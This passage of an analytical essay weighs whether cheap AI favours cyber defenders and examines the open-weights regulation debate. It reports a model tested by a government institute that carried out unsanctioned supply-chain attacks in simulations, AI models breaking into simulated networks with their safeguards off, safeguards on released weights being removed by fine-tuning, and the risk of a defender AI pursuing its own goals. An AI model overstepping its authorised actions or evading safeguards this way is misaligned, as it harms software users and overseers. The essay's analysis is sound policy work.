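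Nielsen points out that defending is not guaranteed to be as easy as attacking. He mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognize them. He thinks the best skeptical reply is that people could control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for genetic sequences and use the police, with a superintelligence to help. These measures don't require anyone to list every possible virus, so they seem a better basis for optimism than 40,000 vaccines. Nielsen worries that AI may improve too fast for institutions to keep up.

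### What happened in cybersecurity in 2026

The nearest thing to a test of Socher's argument comes from computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed them as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

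This is good evidence that AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. But attackers exploited as many flaws as before, so the extra flaws seem to have gone unused. Mosk also couldn't see whether customers installed the fixes. And the defenders had a much better model than the attackers, so the result doesn't show what happens when both sides have the same AI, the situation Socher thinks favors defense.

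The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI can attack computer networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a way in. A model first beat AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

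A real company would probably be harder to break into, because the models had their safeguards off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The result still shows how fast *c* is falling. A company that spent the same $50 checking its own network could find the hole first, but it would still have to fix it.

Defenders have had trouble fixing software flaws. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Companies were rushing emergency patches into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and experts thought this was probably a major factor in that month's outages. The causes remained unclear, and officials had seen no sign that the outages were related. Anne Neuberger, a former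 White House cybersecurity official who is now a technology investor, still thought AI was more useful to defenders than to attackers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less optimistic. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives one reason for such a gap. Critical industries need reliable tools but have no standard way to check the quality of AI ones, a problem that doesn't hold attackers back. When Chismon gave his warning, attacks had not risen nearly as much as patches. Two months later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. This is awkward for Socher's argument, because the attacks exploited weaknesses that defenders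 already knew about and many had still not fixed.

### The defender's own AI

Socher's model is about human attackers who use AI as a tool. It assumes that the defenders' AI does what they ask, so it can't show that a superintelligence would be safe. A defender who follows his plan would ask an AI to work out every way to kill people or break into their computers, and then to design the vaccines and patches that everyone uses. If that AI had goals of its own, this role would put it in a very strong position to pursue them. Having several superintelligences might help, as Socher believes, but only if they don't all go wrong in the same way.

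Current evidence shows that people can't take a capable AI defender's obedience for granted. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other systems rely on, so a tendency to carry them out is a serious fault in a model that people might want to use to write patches. The simulations don't show that the model wanted to harm anyone.

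Jeff Clune, Socher's co-founder at Recursive, seems much more worried than Socher. Clune writes that he takes the risks "extremely seriously" and has lost many nights' sleep over them. He has co-authored a paper in *Science* calling for humanity to prioritize AI safety, and others warning that algorithms designed to keep producing new things can surprise the people who made them. He is building the technology anyway, for three reasons. He thinks the benefits, such as curing all diseases, outweigh the risks. He believes someone will inevitably build self-improving AI, so careful people should be among those who do. He also thinks the same methods can make AI safer, by automatically finding a model's failures and fixing them.

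That last reason is close to Socher's idea of having an AI attack a system to protect it, except that for Clune the system that needs repair is the AI itself. This addresses the problem Socher leaves out, though it still depends on the tests finding the failures that matter. Clune's argument that self-improving AI is inevitable is weaker. Even if someone was always going to build it, another well-funded company working on it could make it arrive sooner, leaving less time for the safety research he wants. Clune promises that Recursive will put safety first and expand its safety research "as needed", but he doesn't say what would make the company stop.

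## Open models and regulation

Socher's argument that cheap intelligence favors defenders is also his main argument for open models. He thinks defenders benefit even more if both sides have the same models. A bank could run the model its attackers are probably using, see how that model would try to break in, and close those routes first. LeCun and Ng also want open models, but LeCun is mainly worried about who will control AI, and Ng about who will be able to build with it.

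### Security, power and access

Socher's condition is that both sides have the same open models "or a similar level of reasoning". Two closed models of equal ability would also meet that condition, so his argument is for equality between attackers and defenders, and openness is one way to get it. Defenders would do better still with a stronger model than the attackers have, which a few American firms got when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Openness improves security only if closed models would leave defenders worse off. They might, because a closed model may refuse to help users test their own network by hacking it, a small hospital may be unable to afford the model, or thieves may steal it.

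In October 2023 LeCun warned that if regulation eliminated open-source AI, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI platforms and therefore "people's entire digital diet", as DailyAI reported. The worry makes sense if people come to get most of their news and answers from AI assistants, because whoever trains an assistant can influence what it tells them. A university or broadcaster can retrain an open model to suit its own language and values, but it still depends on a rich company to train the original and keep releasing new ones.

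Ng compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that does far more good than harm. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he argued that much of the talent in generative AI is in the United States, and that barriers to open source would make it harder for other nations to catch up. Two months earlier, LeCun had told US senators nearly the opposite, that open-sourcing would let America improve its models faster than potential adversaries could build on them (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023).

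Both could be right if openness narrows America's lead without ending it, but each man made the part of the argument that suited his audience, Ng at international summits and LeCun before the Senate's intelligence committee. So far Ng's part has held up better. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026, and its weights were free to download. This shows that American openness didn't keep Kimi K3's makers behind, but not that it helped them catch up.

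The three goals can conflict. If a law made every leading company publish the weights of its best model as soon as it finished training, that would weaken the companies LeCun worries about and give every nation the best AI for free. But criminals would get the model on the same day as hospitals that take months to install a patch, so security would probably get worse. A different law might give banks, hospitals and software makers each new model six months before anyone else. Security would probably improve, but a company or a government would decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of control LeCun fears.

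None of the three seems to have said which goal should take priority. LeCun came closest when he told the senators that not every model "can or should be open sourced", but he didn't say which ones should stay closed.

### The campaign against restrictions

In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. That April, Ng and LeCun recorded a conversation opposing the pause. LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and said the Ottoman Empire had stopped the printing press and become an intellectual backwater. He wanted governments to regulate products and leave research and development alone. Ng thought competing labs would never agree to slow down and a pause imposed by law would be worse. He preferred more safety research, auditing and public funding.

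In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, an audience member asked whether Ng and LeCun were concerned that a few companies would own all the most advanced models. LeCun said no, and Ng was only a little concerned. LeCun expected many models of similar ability to appear soon, some of them open. Six months later he warned of a catastrophe in which a few companies controlled AI. That warning was about what would happen if regulation stopped the open models he was counting on, so he hadn't necessarily changed his mind.

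By then both men were accusing AI companies of wanting that regulation. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes Ng telling the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Futurism quotes LeCun accusing Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", which means shaping the rules to protect companies from competitors. He thought Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, but weren't lobbying for themselves.

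Ng and LeCun also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* that year. The statement granted that bad actors could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and called openness "an antidote, not a poison". In his November letter, Ng approved of the rules in the European Union's AI Act for uses such as sorting job applications, but objected to the reporting duties it placed on anyone who developed a large general-purpose model. The final Act gave broad exemptions to open models that did not pose systemic risks.

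Ng's distinction between a technology and its applications works well when a company sells a product, because a regulator can inspect, for example, a medical device that uses AI and punish the manufacturer if the device hurts someone. It works badly for a criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home, since there is no product to inspect and the criminal won't apply for approval. Regulators can easily intervene against that kind of misuse only before the developer releases the weights.

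The debate resumed in July 2026, amid alarm over Kimi K3 and the break-ins during security tests. Hassabis proposed a standards body, paid for by the industry and overseen by the government, to test the most advanced models before release. Dozens of companies replied with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter arguing, much as Socher does, that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. Amodei then called for mandatory safety testing.

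On August 5 Ng appeared with Hinton and Fei-Fei Li at a conference in Las Vegas and repeated an accusation he had made in 2023. According to *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026), he said that the labs that had warned of extinction were now lobbying to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". Li thought the choice between open and closed was a false one. She pointed out that physicists publish most of their nuclear research, while governments tightly control uranium. Hinton distrusted the companies as much as Ng did, but drew the opposite conclusion. He said that every industry would like to escape regulation, and that AI companies had spent heavily to persuade the public that regulation is like a brake, when he thinks it is more like a steering wheel.

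Hinton and Ng could both be right about the companies, since a company can dislike rules in general and still welcome one that hurts its rivals more. But Ng's charge fit the facts less well in 2026 than in 2023. OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, had just signed the letter supporting open weights. Anthropic had not signed, but it said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). It did want a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. This could make strong open models harder to build without banning them.

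Rules can also favor big companies when nobody intends them to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require, while startups and open-source developers do not. That is a good reason to exempt small developers or have the government pay for the tests, but it isn't evidence that the danger is invented, because companies can also gain from people's fear of a real danger.

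### What Socher and LeCun have released

Socher seems to have stayed out of the campaign. Mozilla displays 82 of the 1,821 signatures first, and his is not among them. He also doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the EU's AI Act. He has shown his support for openness more through his work. He and his co-authors made GloVe freely available in 2014, and on October 21, 2026, Recursive released the weights of its first model, Flint, under a license that lets anyone use and change it.

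Flint is a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. It has 40 billion parameters but uses 2.5 billion of them for each token. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* credits much of the work to the company's automated research system, the Eureka Machine, which proposes ideas, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. For example, the system searched for Flint's architecture and found a way to compress the trained model with little loss of quality. A small team of people and AI agents built Flint from scratch in under four months.

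Recursive published Flint and a program for running it, but seems to have kept the Eureka Machine to itself. Flint is a modest release, since Recursive says it may need more guidance than the larger closed models. The Eureka Machine matters much more to the company's plan, because a system that keeps improving AI could give its owner a growing lead over everyone else. Socher's security argument depends on attackers and defenders having similar AI, which they would not have if one side held such a lead. He may have good reasons to keep the system private, such as safety or his duty to investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic could give the same reasons for keeping their models closed.

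LeCun's record is harder to interpret. Meta released its Llama models while he was its chief AI scientist, and he publicly defended the policy. But he told the Senate that his job didn't involve developing products or policies, so Llama's release is better evidence of Meta's views than of his. Meta launched more open models in August 2026, after he had left.

### Weights that nobody can recall

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern advanced open models, states the main objection to them. Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't take them back. Users can then get around the safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, which also work on some closed models, or by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) until it stops refusing harmful requests. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban users and fix the model for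 everyone at once. Even the industry letter in favor of open weights admits that they carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

In the 2023 conversation, Ng relied on governments' power to shut AI down. Supporters of the pause had cited a 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, where biologists agreed on containment rules for research that altered DNA. Ng thought those rules were sensible because no government can shut off a pathogen once it has escaped, but he said governments could make AI companies shut down their servers. Governments could do that with GPT-4, but they can't shut down a model that people have copied onto thousands of laptops, and in the same conversation Ng called Meta's release of LLaMA "a great thing". LeCun's advice to try products on a small scale and stop any that did real harm also doesn't work for a model that people have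 already copied.

LeCun replies that an open community will find and fix a model's flaws. This helps everyone who installs the fixed version, but an attacker can keep the old one. Ng accepts that people will misuse open models, but thinks the benefits are far greater. He may well be right about fraud and spam. Whether he is right about engineered viruses depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10 will not accept a risk that seems worth taking to someone who puts it at one in 10 million.

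Socher has the best reply, because he wants to fix the systems under attack rather than the model. If a hospital has closed every way into its network, it doesn't matter which model its attackers have downloaded. But the hospital has to finish before a capable model is available to download, so a lot depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, came out in mid-November. If the gap stays the same, anyone will be able to download a model with similar skills by about June 2027. AISI ran its test with the safeguards off, which overstates the danger of a closed model as the public can use it but is realistic for an open model.

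The gap gives defenders half a year to use the best closed models before attackers can use equally good open ones. This head start makes today's open models safer, but none of the three can fully welcome the gap. If open models caught up, as LeCun and Ng would like, the head start would disappear. Hinton told the Las Vegas audience about research at the University of Toronto on a cheap computer worm that uses a language model to find new security flaws as it spreads. If such a worm ran on an open model, no company could cut off its access to the model.

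### Who gains

All three men had money or a career at stake. LeCun worked for Meta when he accused the heads of its competitors OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it could afford to give models away, while a free rival to ChatGPT would hurt OpenAI. LeCun now runs a startup that would benefit if governments left research alone. Ng signed the Mozilla statement on behalf of AI Fund, which invests in AI companies, and free models cut costs for companies that build on them. His letter defending open source ended with an advertisement for a course on making language models safe, created with a company in AI Fund's portfolio, a connection he disclosed.

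Socher's investors include Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on and was among the first to sign the July letter. Nvidia has also promoted Flint. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports Nvidia's statement that code from the Eureka Machine made Flint 55% faster on Nvidia's machines. Strict rules on automated AI research would hurt Recursive more than almost any other company, because that research is its whole business.

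The companies they accuse have interests at least as strong. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to closed models, which free models of similar quality make harder to sell. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders were calling for regulation while lobbying hard for rules that favored them, and that they disagreed about what the rules should be. Since both sides stand to gain, it is better to judge a law by what it requires and of whom. In Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, supporters of a bill on catastrophic risks say that in practice it places no restrictions on open models and expensive ones on the closed labs. Opponents still attacked it for "killing open source". If the supporters are right, the bill would have been most expensive for the companies accused of regulatory capture, though Mowshowitz had not yet read it.
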